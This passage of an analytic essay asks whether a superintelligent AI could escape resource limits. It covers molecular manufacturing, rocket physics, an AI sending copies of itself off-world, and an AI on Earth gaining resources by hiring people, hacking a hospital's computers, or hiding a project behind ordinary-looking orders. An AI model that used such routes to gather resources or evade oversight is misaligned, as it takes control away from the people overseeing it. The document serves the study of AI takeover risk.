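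## Whether molecular manufacturing would remove the need for industry

The castaway needs a long supply chain to turn sand into a chip, but a living cell needs none to copy itself. An alga about a thousandth of a millimetre wide can become two within a day, using sunlight, air, water and a few dissolved minerals. If a superintelligence could build a machine that copied itself this way and also made other things to order, it could start with almost nothing. It would need no mines or power stations, and the copies would do the work that one person can't.

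The first machine could be extremely small, because doubling quickly makes up for a small start. If it weighed as much as a tiny alga, about a quadrillionth of a kilogram, it and its copies would need about 70 doublings to reach a thousand tonnes, compared with 20 for a castaway who begins with a kilogram of tools. At one doubling a day, the smaller start would add only 50 days. However, limited sunlight would slow the growth before the end. An island of one square kilometre receives about ten trillion joules of sunlight a day, and a kilogram of dry plant matter holds about 20 million. Machines that stored 2% of the sunlight, which is good for a plant, would add about ten tonnes a day once they covered the island. At that rate, they would still produce a thousand tonnes in about 100 days.

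Molecular manufacturing could therefore invalidate most of the castaway argument, but only if three separate claims are true. Molecular manufacturing machines must be physically possible, the agent must be able to design one with few trials, and the agent must be able to build the first one without an existing laboratory. Writers sometimes defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

### Drexler's machines and living cells

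The engineer Eric Drexler set out the proposal for molecular manufacturing in detail in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny arm holds a reactive molecule and presses it against the exact spot where it should bond. A factory of such arms, with gears and belts on the same scale, could build many products atom by atom, including the parts of another factory.

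Molecular machines would have to copy themselves to make material in bulk. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years to build it.

According to the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Drexler picked designs he could analyse, even when better ones probably existed. For example, he described computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic ones. One of his gears has about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Yudkowsky and Soares write that with technology of this kind, tiny factories could double in number every hour.

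Yudkowsky and Soares offer living cells as proof that machines of this general kind are possible. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order set by a list of instructions. Some of the resulting proteins help to make other materials, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to improve on cells because evolution is a poor designer. Evolution can build something complicated only if each step is useful by itself. A nerve in the giraffe runs from the brain down the neck and back up to the throat, about 15 feet in all, because the giraffe inherited a route that was short in fish. Proteins are also weak, since the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

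Cells prove that a machine can copy itself from simple ingredients. The palm trees on the castaway's island are made of such machines, but she is still stuck because palms make wood and coconuts regardless of what she wants. Cells also work in water, with soft parts that bind weakly and release easily. Drexler's machines would be stiff and would hold their parts with strong bonds, which makes releasing those parts one of the hardest problems. The weak forces that Yudkowsky and Soares count against protein may be part of the reason cells work at all. Cells are therefore good evidence that programmable machines resembling cells are possible, but weaker evidence for diamond ones.

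### Ten months with diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), the physicist who had replied to Yudkowsky about the falling apple, looks into how far research on such machines had got. The title uses a phrase of Yudkowsky's that titotal could not find in any scientific paper, though there was research behind it. In the early 2000s Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had earlier worked on NASA's design for a lunar factory, started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then build many at once. All this was meant to work by 2023, with commercial nanofactories following by 2030.

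Nearly all of the group's publications were theoretical. One simulated a tool for laying a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool can't grip the pair, so it has to bond to it, let the pair bond to the diamond, and then pull until its own bond breaks. But the tool may pull the carbon off again, which the calculations showed would take about one electronvolt less energy than leaving it behind (breaking a strong chemical bond takes about five). In the simulations, a tool with silicon at its tip failed every time, and one with germanium failed four times out of five. A later paper reported that the germanium tool always succeeded in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools would also ruin one another if they touched.

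The only experimental team to join the project was that of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas. His group spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that. Without a clear image, the team could not have told whether a carbon atom had landed in the right place. They switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, but never placed carbon on diamond.

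Moriarty told titotal that in the 33 years since IBM researchers had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell out the company's name in xenon atoms, nobody had used such microscopes to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they could work at all, and recalled that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest.

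### Carbon on silicon

Since then, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has done on silicon what the Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to do on diamond. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its papers.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between the two, but the experimenter rarely knows how the atoms at the tip are arranged. The company's method, described by Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoids this problem by putting a flat silicon crystal where the tip would be and standing tall molecules of known structure on the surface below. Each molecule acts as a tip and produces an image of the crystal above it. It can also react with the crystal, for example by pulling off one chosen hydrogen atom.

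*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same kind of molecule to add carbon. Each molecule holds a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium atom. The experimenters pressed the pair against a prepared gap in the crystal's hydrogen coating, then drew back, leaving the carbon behind. They made an X from nine pairs (18 atoms), and in other experiments extended pairs into chains of four atoms. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), also reports the removal of single silicon atoms.

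| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

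The four carbon steps, done in order, produce a pattern of eight atoms. Multiplying their success rates gives about a 70% chance of finishing it without a mistake. Drexler's gear would take about 1,750 steps at two atoms each, so even a 50% chance of a flawless gear would require no more than one failure in about 2,500 steps. An arm that could repair its mistakes wouldn't need to be so reliable. Blue and colleagues have made a start on repair, sometimes finding a loose silicon atom left over from an earlier step and picking it up.

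These are the company's own preprints, and other laboratories still need to repeat the work. If the results hold up, titotal's estimate of 60 years may be too long, since the step that the earlier project failed at now works more than 90% of the time on a different material. The earlier project presumably failed partly because too little effort went into it. One team tried for ten months, whereas the 2025 paper has 60 authors and the Canadian government has helped pay for the work. But each molecule delivers its carbon only once, and nothing the company has described can place atoms by itself. Even a ribosome, which has more than 100,000 atoms, can't copy itself without the rest of the cell.

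### How many trials a design would need

A superintelligence might not need decades of such experiments, but *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post that appeared a few months before titotal's, argues that it would still need many. According to the post, a superintelligence could learn from much less data than people do, but would still need some. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already tested every chip on it, but nobody has yet made or tested the parts of a nanomachine.

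One possible answer is to simulate the parts. Physicists know the laws that govern them, but an exact quantum calculation has to cover every combination of positions the electrons could occupy. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom together have 28 electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, those electrons could occupy 10⁸⁴ combinations of positions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

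Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for a common, fairly fast method grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for a more accurate one grows roughly as the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer takes a minute to apply the fast method to 100 outer electrons and 100 minutes to apply the accurate one.

| Outer electrons | Cheap method | Accurate method |
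|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Drexler's gear probably has something like 10,000 outer electrons, and each calculation covers only one arrangement of its atoms.

A commenter on the post points out that a designer can use the computationally intensive method for a few basic parts of the gear and simpler rules for everything built from them, just as a circuit designer doesn't model the charges moving inside each transistor. Cowie and colleagues did something similar, using a quantum calculation for the atoms near the reaction and a less intensive one for the rest. This approach works well for stiff parts that only turn or slide, but less well where bonds form and break, because a small error there can change the result.

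In the Ottawa experiments, for example, whether the carbon stayed on the crystal depended on which of two bonds broke first. Cowie and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.200 electronvolts for the bond to the tool and 5.139 for the bond to the crystal. Going by those figures alone, the carbon should usually have come away with the tool, yet it stayed on the crystal in 184 of 197 trials. A simulation of the whole movement agreed with the experiment, but it appeared in the same paper, so we can't tell whether it would have predicted the result beforehand.

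On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would always remove silicon. They reasoned that replacing the germanium with carbon would make the tool hold its carbon pair more tightly, and the redesigned tool removed silicon in all 163 trials. Their reasoning saved them a long search, but they knew what to fix because they had seen the first tool fail.

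In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict protein folding, the way a chain of amino acids settles into its final shape. AlphaFold 2, an AI system nowhere near superintelligent, has since predicted the shapes of a great many natural proteins. A designer's task might be easier still, because designers can choose proteins that fold in especially predictable ways. AlphaFold 2's success is a strong reason to distrust confident claims that a calculation is out of reach. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades, and no such collection exists for Drexler's machines.

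Another commenter argues that a design can work even if its designer is wrong about some of the details. He quotes Drexler on aircraft wings, which engineers make stronger than necessary because they can't predict every crack. The commenter adds that a superintelligence could also include several solutions to the same problem. If a machine has 50 essential functions and each has a 90% chance of working as designed, the whole machine has about a 0.5% chance of working. With three independent designs for each function, that chance rises to about 95%. This calculation assumes the designs fail independently, but all three would fail if they relied on the same mistaken belief about which surfaces stick together.

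The post's author replies that even 10,000 parallel attempts wouldn't be enough, because the necessary information isn't in any existing data. The commenter compares this to someone in the 1500s saying that people would never learn what the Sun is made of because nobody could go there for a sample. Sunlight did contain the answer, but chemists could read it only after heating known elements in a laboratory and recording the light that each gave off.

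A superintelligence might also speed up the trials. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. This shows how much a project can speed up once people improve its slowest step. The researchers did so by building better machines, which is easier in a country that already makes machines.

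titotal and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued about the number of trials in the comments on titotal's post. Both were more than 90% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium is possible, though Kokotajlo gave diamond-like machines about an 80% chance and titotal gave them at most 10%. They disagreed more about how long the work would take. Kokotajlo asked whether a million cooperating superintelligences could do it in a few years, and put the chance that we'll see some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%. titotal thought they probably couldn't. Laboratories with human staff would work at human speed, and an automated laboratory would itself take years to build. Kokotajlo replied that the humans would only have to carry out instructions, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year with a whole nation's help. He admitted that his numbers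 were guesses and suspected that titotal's were too.

### The laboratory the castaway lacks

Unlike Kokotajlo's superintelligences, the castaway has no nation to build her a laboratory. Even if she knew exactly where every atom of a self-copying machine should go, she would still need a way to put them there. The only known way of placing carbon atoms one pair at a time uses a high vacuum, a temperature of 4 kelvin, a very pure silicon crystal and specially made molecules. She would therefore need much of the chip industry's equipment to make the first such machine, even though it might weigh almost nothing.

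The cells already on the island are a more promising start. She could breed better yeast or grain, but only through changes that help at every step, as in evolution. To redesign a cell, she would have to read and write DNA, which takes purified chemicals and precise instruments. A superintelligence might find a cruder method that nobody has thought of. No law of physics forbids such a method, but no experiment so far suggests one.

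An AI limited to one computer running on 200 watts would have trouble even designing nanomachines. One commenter on the one-shot post describes a circular dependency in which an AI needs enormous computing power to design nanomachines and needs nanomachines to get enormous computing power. This is much less of a problem for an AI that can use existing data centres.

An AI with access to laboratories can run experiments to develop its first molecular machine, which a castaway with only sand and driftwood can't do. The machine still has to be possible, and if the AI is in a hurry, it has to succeed with few trials. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could, because they regard the design as "mostly like a cognitive challenge", but they add that their case for the danger of AI doesn't depend on this guess. If they are wrong, the AI can keep running experiments for another twenty years.

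## What it takes to leave an isolated place

A castaway who will never make a microchip, let alone a self-copying machine, may still be able to leave her island. A boat takes far less industry to build than a chip, and a signal fire takes less than a boat. A rocket takes far more than a boat, so her chances of leaving depend greatly on whether she is surrounded by water or by empty space.

### Rafts and calls for help

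In 1947 the Norwegian explorer Thor Heyerdahl and five companions travelled about 6,900 kilometres from Peru to Polynesia on a raft of balsa logs tied with rope. The voyage took 101 days. They carried a radio, charts and tinned food, and a tug towed them clear of the coast, so a lone castaway would have a harder time. But logs and rope were enough to carry six people most of the way across an ocean. At the raft's average speed, each kilogram had about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, which came from the wind and current, whereas a kilogram in low Earth orbit has about 30 million joules of kinetic energy.

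Calling for help can take even less. Smoke or a mirror is enough to signal a passing ship, and a simple spark transmitter can reach ships beyond the horizon. A position and a plea for rescue fit into a few hundred bits. But somebody has to notice the signal and be willing to come.

Claiming that a superintelligence couldn't leave an island is different from claiming that it couldn't leave a planet. Anyone who makes the first claim has to explain why it couldn't build a raft or signal for help. For example, the island might have no trees, or there might be nobody elsewhere to see a signal. Leaving a planet takes much more than the materials for a raft, and no human society could do it until the twentieth century.

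### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing mass backwards. The speed it gains is

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

Here Δ*v* is the delta-v, *v*ₑ is the speed at which the exhaust leaves the rocket, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with its fuel, and *m*₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. The fraction *m*₀/*m*₁ is called the mass ratio, and ln is the natural logarithm. Speed grows slowly with fuel because the fuel burned first has to push all the fuel burned later.

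With an exhaust speed of 3.5 km/s, each doubling of the mass ratio adds about 2.4 km/s. Reaching Earth orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to air resistance and gravity. That requires a mass ratio of nearly 15, or almost 14 tonnes of fuel for each tonne that reaches orbit.

The tonne that arrives includes tanks and engines, and their mass is a serious problem. According to jatan.space's *Rocket equation 101*, the Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon was about 85% fuel, 13% structure and 2% spacecraft. If it had flown as one piece with an exhaust speed of 3.5 km/s, it would have gained only 6.6 km/s. It gained more speed by dropping each section, or stage, when its tanks were empty.

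Suppose that when each stage of a rocket ignites, 75% of the rocket's remaining mass is that stage's fuel, 10% is its tanks and engines, and 15% is everything above it. Each stage then adds 4.85 km/s. Two stages are enough to reach orbit, and the payload is 15% of 15%, or about 2%, of the launch mass.

Better engine design can't raise the exhaust speed much, because burning a fuel releases a limited amount of energy. Hydrogen and oxygen give about 4.4 km/s in good engines, and would give little more than 5 km/s if all the heat became motion. *A Tether-Assisted Space Launch System for Super-Earths* (Howe, 2018) reports that the most powerful chemical fuel ever tested, a mixture of lithium, fluorine and hydrogen, reached about 5.3 km/s.

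The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903. According to Epoch AI, he calculated 41 years before any rocket reached space that liquid fuels could take one there, but gunpowder could not. He could do the calculation with pen and paper, but getting a rocket to space required other people to produce liquid oxygen, pumps and engines.

### The Moon is easier to leave and harder to build on

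Escape from the Moon's surface takes only about 2.4 km/s, so a mass ratio of 2 is enough. The upper part of the Apollo lunar lander, which carried two astronauts from the surface back to lunar orbit, was about half fuel and flew as a single stage.

Gunpowder illustrates the trade-off. Its exhaust leaves at roughly 1 km/s at best. The castaway might make some from charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre, but reaching orbit from Earth would require a mass ratio of about 12,000, even without counting the casing. On the Moon a ratio of 11 would be enough, but the Moon has very little carbon or nitrogen, so she would have almost nothing to make gunpowder from.

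The Moon has plenty of oxygen in its rocks. A reader commenting on Tolley's *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017) points out that oxygen makes up 86% of the weight of hydrogen-oxygen propellant, so only the hydrogen, the other 14%, would have to be brought from elsewhere. Extracting oxygen from rock requires a furnace and a power supply, and every serious design for a lunar factory begins with tonnes of machinery from Earth.

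### Planets that may trap their inhabitants

Planets heavier than Earth are much harder to leave. *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult* (Hippke, 2018) considers a rocky planet like Kepler-20 b, which has nearly ten times Earth's mass. Its escape speed is about 27.1 km/s, compared with 11.2 km/s for Earth. For a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3.4 km/s, the mass ratio rises from about 26 to about 2,700, so the same payload needs 104 times as much fuel.

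Hippke then allows for tanks and engines by starting from a real rocket, the Falcon Heavy, which weighs 83 times as much as the payload it can send to escape speed. On the heavier planet, a scaled-up version would need 9,000 tonnes of fuel for each tonne of payload. Launching the 6.2-tonne James Webb Space Telescope would take 55,000 tonnes of fuel, and a 45-tonne Apollo mission would take about 400,000, which Hippke thinks is probably the most anyone could afford.

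These estimates may be optimistic, because a rocket with more stages also carries more tanks and engines. A rocket built from the stages described above would need six of them to exceed 27.1 km/s and would weigh about 88,000 tonnes per tonne of payload. If it burned hydrogen, it would need five stages and weigh about 13,000 tonnes per tonne of payload.

The astronaut Don Pettit sets a much stricter limit, according to *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here*. He assumes that a rocket can be at most 96% propellant. That is a mass ratio of 25, which gives a single-stage hydrogen rocket about 14 km/s. A rocket with several stages can exceed this limit, but it would have to be enormous.

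Quiroga Rodríguez (2024), in *Introducing the Exoplanet Escape Factor and the Fishbowl Worlds*, proposes measuring how hard a planet is to leave by dividing its escape speed by Earth's. He puts the cut-off at 2.2 and calls planets above it "fishbowl worlds", whose inhabitants cannot physically reach space. By this measure, Kepler-103b, at 2.05, is a borderline case, and Kepler-131c, at 3.13, is a fishbowl world. He adds that the inhabitants of such a planet could still send radio signals into space.

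Quiroga Rodríguez bases the cut-off on Hippke's work, but Hippke's example has a factor of 2.4 and Hippke considers it escapable. The equation contains no cut-off. With Hippke's exhaust speed, going from a factor of 2.1 to 2.3 roughly doubles the fuel. Quiroga Rodríguez is therefore wrong that no conceivable amount of fuel would be enough.

Hippke makes a similar overstatement about planets with ten times Earth's surface gravity, where he thinks each launch would burn a sizable fraction of the planet. If such a planet had twice Earth's radius, its escape speed would be about 50 km/s, and launching a one-tonne payload would take about two million tonnes of fuel, even if the tanks weighed nothing. Such a rocket would be impractical, but its fuel would be a negligible fraction of the planet's mass.

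A planet's star can also make escape difficult. *Interstellar Escape from Proxima b is Barely Possible with Chemical Rockets* (2018) gives about 65 km/s as the speed needed to leave the nearest star's system from its planet Proxima b. A rocket launched in the direction of the planet's motion would need to supply only about 30 km/s of that. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Limitations of Chemical Propulsion for Interstellar Escape from Habitable Zones*, treat a mass ratio of 1,000 as the practical limit and conclude that chemical rockets would not get a civilisation away from stars with less than a fifth of the Sun's mass. That may be too pessimistic, since their formula gives a ratio of only about 100 for a star of that mass with typical brightness.

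### Ways round chemical rockets

A nuclear thermal rocket heats hydrogen in a reactor and has an exhaust speed of around 8 km/s. For Hippke's heavy planet, that would cut the mass ratio from 2,700 to about 30. American engineers tested such engines on the ground decades ago. The engines require enriched uranium, so an agent without advanced industry would find a nuclear thermal rocket harder to build than a chemical one.

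Howe suggests using chemical fuel only to reach low orbit, which on the same planet takes 19.2 km/s and a mass ratio of 134. An ion thruster, which uses electricity to expel a thin stream of very fast particles, could then slowly push the craft away, but it is far too weak to lift anything off the ground. Light sails, which Lingam and Loeb recommend for leaving dim stars, are also too weak for liftoff. Near Earth, sunlight presses on a mirror with about nine millionths of a newton per square metre.

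A space elevator would let a vehicle climb a cable into orbit without fuel. Howe puts its length at about 100,000 kilometres, and carbon nanotubes, the strongest known material for the job, are barely strong enough for Earth's gravity. He prefers a much shorter cable that spins in orbit. A rocket docks with one end as it swings low, rides round to the top and lets go at a higher speed. On a large super-Earth, a spinning nanotube cable would reduce the speed the rocket has to supply from 27.1 to 16.3 km/s. Above Earth, a cable of ordinary Kevlar would reduce it from 11.2 to 5.2 km/s. But a rocket has to put the first strand into orbit unaided, so the cable can help only with later departures.

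Unlike Earth, the Moon has no air in the way, so an electric track could launch cargo straight off the surface. With an acceleration of 100 times Earth's gravity, which computer chips can survive, a track three kilometres long would bring the cargo to 2.4 km/s. This takes only 0.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The track needs accurately placed coils along its whole length and a way to deliver the energy in about two and a half seconds.

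### Leaving as a signal

Unlike a human castaway, a software agent weighs nothing, so it could leave by transmitting a copy of itself. The original would stay behind, but a copy is enough if the agent wants something with its goals and abilities to be at work elsewhere.

The time needed to send a program out is its size in bits divided by the data rate. For example, Kimi K3, an AI model that anyone can download, is about 1.56 terabytes, or 12.5 trillion bits, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

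In April 2026, during Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, NASA sent data to Earth by laser at 260 megabits a second, compared with single-digit megabits a second by radio. A laser on the Psyche spacecraft sustained 6.25 megabits a second from 390 million kilometres away, about as far as Mars ever gets from Earth, according to *NASA’s Laser Comms Demo Makes Deep Space Record, Completes First Phase*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*, Franck Marchis and Ignacio López-Francos estimate that current technology could send about 100 bits a second between stars.

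| Link | Bits per second | Time to send Kimi K3 without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Moon to Earth by laser | 260 million | 13 hours |
| Moon to Earth by radio | 5 million | 29 days |
| Mars to Earth by laser, near maximum distance | 6.25 million | 23 days |
| To the nearest star | 100 | 4,000 years |
| Hand-built spark transmitter | 10 | 40,000 years |

Real links are rarely open all the time. According to JPL's *NASA’s Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025), the Psyche experiment delivered 13.6 trillion bits in two years, barely enough for one copy of Kimi K3. An agent could compress itself, though this would probably reduce its abilities. It could instead send a 200-bit plea for help, which would take 20 seconds at ten bits a second.

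The receiver needs more equipment than the sender. To receive data from the Psyche spacecraft, JPL used a telescope with a five-metre mirror and very sensitive detectors. JPL also shone a powerful laser at the spacecraft to show it where to aim, so the transmission needed cooperation from someone on Earth. Running Kimi K3 after it arrives would also take specialised AI chips, and its developer recommends at least 64.

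Somebody also has to choose to run the program, unless the signal can take over the receiving computer. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, dismisses the danger of hostile signals from aliens because a computer virus works only if its author knows the target's design in detail. This argument is less reassuring about an AI built on Earth and stranded on the Moon, which might know the design of Earth's computers very well.

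### Which exits are closed

Ordered roughly by what they demand, the exits look like this:

| Exit | Minimum requirements | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Call for help | fire, mirror or simple radio | nobody in range, or nobody willing |
| Raft | logs, rope, stored water | missing materials, on a treeless island |
| Copy sent by laser | transmitter, large telescope, many chips at the far end | no willing receiver |
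| Rocket from the Moon | about one tonne of fuel per tonne lifted | missing materials and machinery |
| Rocket from Earth | two or more stages, and an industry to build them | time and labour |
| Rocket from a large super-Earth | roughly 10,000 tonnes or more per tonne of payload | the size of the industry |

Physical law doesn't rule out any of these ways of leaving, but it does prevent leaving very fast on chemical fuel. According to *Propellantless space exploration* (2025), burning the entire mass of the observable universe as chemical fuel to push a single proton would bring it to only about a thousandth of the speed of light.

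Much lower speeds are already out of reach in practice. *Propulsion Trades for a 2035-2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission* (2026) considers sending a telescope to 650 times Earth's distance from the Sun on a trip lasting 20 to 30 years. A chemical rocket that supplied all the speed itself would need a mass ratio of at least a billion. The fastest existing probes cover three to four times the Earth-Sun distance each year, so the trip would take them 160 to 220 years. A person would not live long enough to complete it, but a machine could if its parts lasted that long.

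## Whether the argument applies to an AI that starts on Earth

Step 4 of the castaway argument is that a real AI is in much the same position as an agent that can't gain greater means. Like the castaway, an AI in a data centre can't make its own chips or electricity. But people already make both, and the AI can talk to people.

### What an AI on Earth starts with

| | Castaway | AI on today's Earth | Who could withhold it |
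|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | what she remembers | most published science | firms and governments with secrets |
| Computing | none | data centres | their owners |
| Network | none | the internet | whoever runs the AI |
| Money | useless | pay for online work, or theft | banks and account holders |
| Helpers | none | millions of people for hire | the helpers themselves |
| Laboratories | none | many that take orders | their staff |
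| Factories | none | many that take orders | their owners |

MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how AI agents being tested in 2026 reached external computer systems. Their surroundings were therefore not resource-poor.

The items in the table all exist on Earth, but people could withhold any of them from an AI. If step 4 means that no sequence of actions leads to greater means, it is false, because people with a keyboard and a bank account rent servers, hire workers and order laboratory supplies every day. A weaker version, that the people who control these things won't let an AI have enough of them, could still be true. But an intelligent agent can influence people's decisions, unlike the amount of copper on an island.

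The seven models in Bottleneck Labs' test had plenty of potential customers but earned nothing, so access to a market is not enough to earn money in it. Their failure reflects their abilities more than their surroundings, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't fail in the same way.

The law also affects what an AI can keep. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from what they call the "resource constraint thesis", that AI agents need money, energy and above all computing power, whatever their goals. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, that could hold property, sign contracts and be taken to court. The company would give its AIs legal access to money, but if they caused harm, a court could take away some of the resources they needed. The proposal relies on computing power being scarce, and it would work less well against an AI that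 had stolen some.

### Knowledge that isn't in books

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes one of the clearest arguments that resources would still hold a superintelligence back in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, late 2023). He accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task, but doubts that a single system would master so many tasks so quickly that it could take over the world.

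Lee thinks chess has misled people, because a chess program can look dozens of moves ahead when the rules are simple and both players see the whole board. He argues that most important work depends more on knowledge, and that knowledge of one subject is often useless in another, as French literature is in rocket design. He therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips. Armies and weapons makers know the most about weapons, and he doubts they would share that knowledge with an AI that wants to build a robot army.

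He also doubts that reading more would take an AI far past human experts. If a physics student reaches the frontier of her field after 20 textbooks, another 180 won't give her a superhuman understanding, because they mostly repeat what she has learned. To go further, she has to make discoveries. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and Lee expects a superintelligence to need similar trial and error. It would need help from people, who will want to know what they are doing and why.

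Lee put this objection to Bostrom in an interview in October 2023. Bostrom agreed that trial and error was a challenge, but suggested that a more intelligent designer could choose a design that still works if some measurements are wrong. He compared it to Lego, where nobody needs to measure whether a brick has clicked into place. Like building nanomachines, this approach works only if somebody has already made and tested the parts.

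One reader of Lee's article objected that computers have also become very good at games with hidden information. AlphaStar, for example, plays the strategy game StarCraft better than almost all people, although each player sees only part of the map. The reader is right that hidden information doesn't protect people from being outplayed. But AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero could practise on games that are easy to repeat, while a chip factory can't be run a million times to find out what goes wrong.

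Lee's strongest point comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A technician may know that a particular machine jams in humid weather, a fact found in no textbook. But a company that wants an AI to help run the machine has good reason to tell the AI about the problem. If thousands of companies use copies of the same AI, the copies will together learn a great deal that no outsider knows. Whether they could combine that knowledge depends on how their makers and customers handle the data. Lee's argument therefore applies better to an AI trying to learn such things from outside than to one that companies have chosen to use.

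### How quickly people hand over the work

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will bring large changes, as electricity and the internet did. They expect these changes to take time because businesses first have to build products around a new AI capability, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, traces their disagreement with people who worry about superintelligence to a single step. Those people tend to assume that a more capable AI will become more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether it does.

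In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that this argument about speed concerns AI's effect on the economy. It doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They say the outcome of attacks depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and they want society to invest in many separate defences.

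The distinction was made about people who misuse AI, but it matters just as much for an AI acting on its own. An AI may have to wait years for a hospital to put it in charge of the pharmacy, but it doesn't have to wait if it breaks into the hospital's computers. Slow adoption therefore limits how much work people give an AI much more than it limits what the AI can take.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. We'd expect gradual effects early on in either case, so the years of slow adoption so far don't show which view is right.

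Amodei's position lies between these extremes. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists limits such as slow experiments, missing data and human resistance, all of which apply to an AI on Earth. But he calls it implausible that such limits would leave better-than-human intelligence with very little to add. His imagined "country of geniuses" in a data centre could get things done in the physical world, partly by directing teams of people. He expects AI to keep getting smarter, with other factors eventually limiting its effect. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asked how anybody could be confident that there was no way round most of these bottlenecks.

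Amodei has since written more about the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He keeps his earlier definition of powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and says this is the level that raises concerns for civilisation. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says the country of geniuses is only a few years away, and discusses how AI will spread through the economy. Someone can evidently believe that other factors limit what intelligence can do and still think that intelligence is dangerous. If such limits cut a project's speed from a thousand times the human pace to ten times, it would still finish a ten-year job in one year.

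### Getting hands by paying for them

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI doesn't need a body of its own if it can pay, persuade or deceive people who have one. MIRI gave a similar answer to the example of Hawking's cat. The head of a shipping company likewise relies on employees and may never touch a ship. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a gradual change, during which the AI still relies on human infrastructure.

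Lee's objection that people want to understand what they are helping with is only partly right. Most people who make screws don't know what their customers will build. An AI could divide a project among many suppliers, so that each saw an ordinary order. This becomes harder as the project grows. A few parcels of chemicals may attract no attention, but a chip factory needs thousands of workers, a lot of electricity and permission to build. An AI would probably have to build one openly, under the name of a company that people trusted.

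An AI on Earth can therefore gain resources in stages, much as the castaway makes an adze before she makes a boat. It could do online work to pay for servers, then use the servers to do more work. Each stage depends on people who could stop it if they knew what was happening and wanted to. One writer tried to use chess to estimate how much intelligence it would take to overcome the resources those people have.

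### Beating a superhuman player with an extra queen

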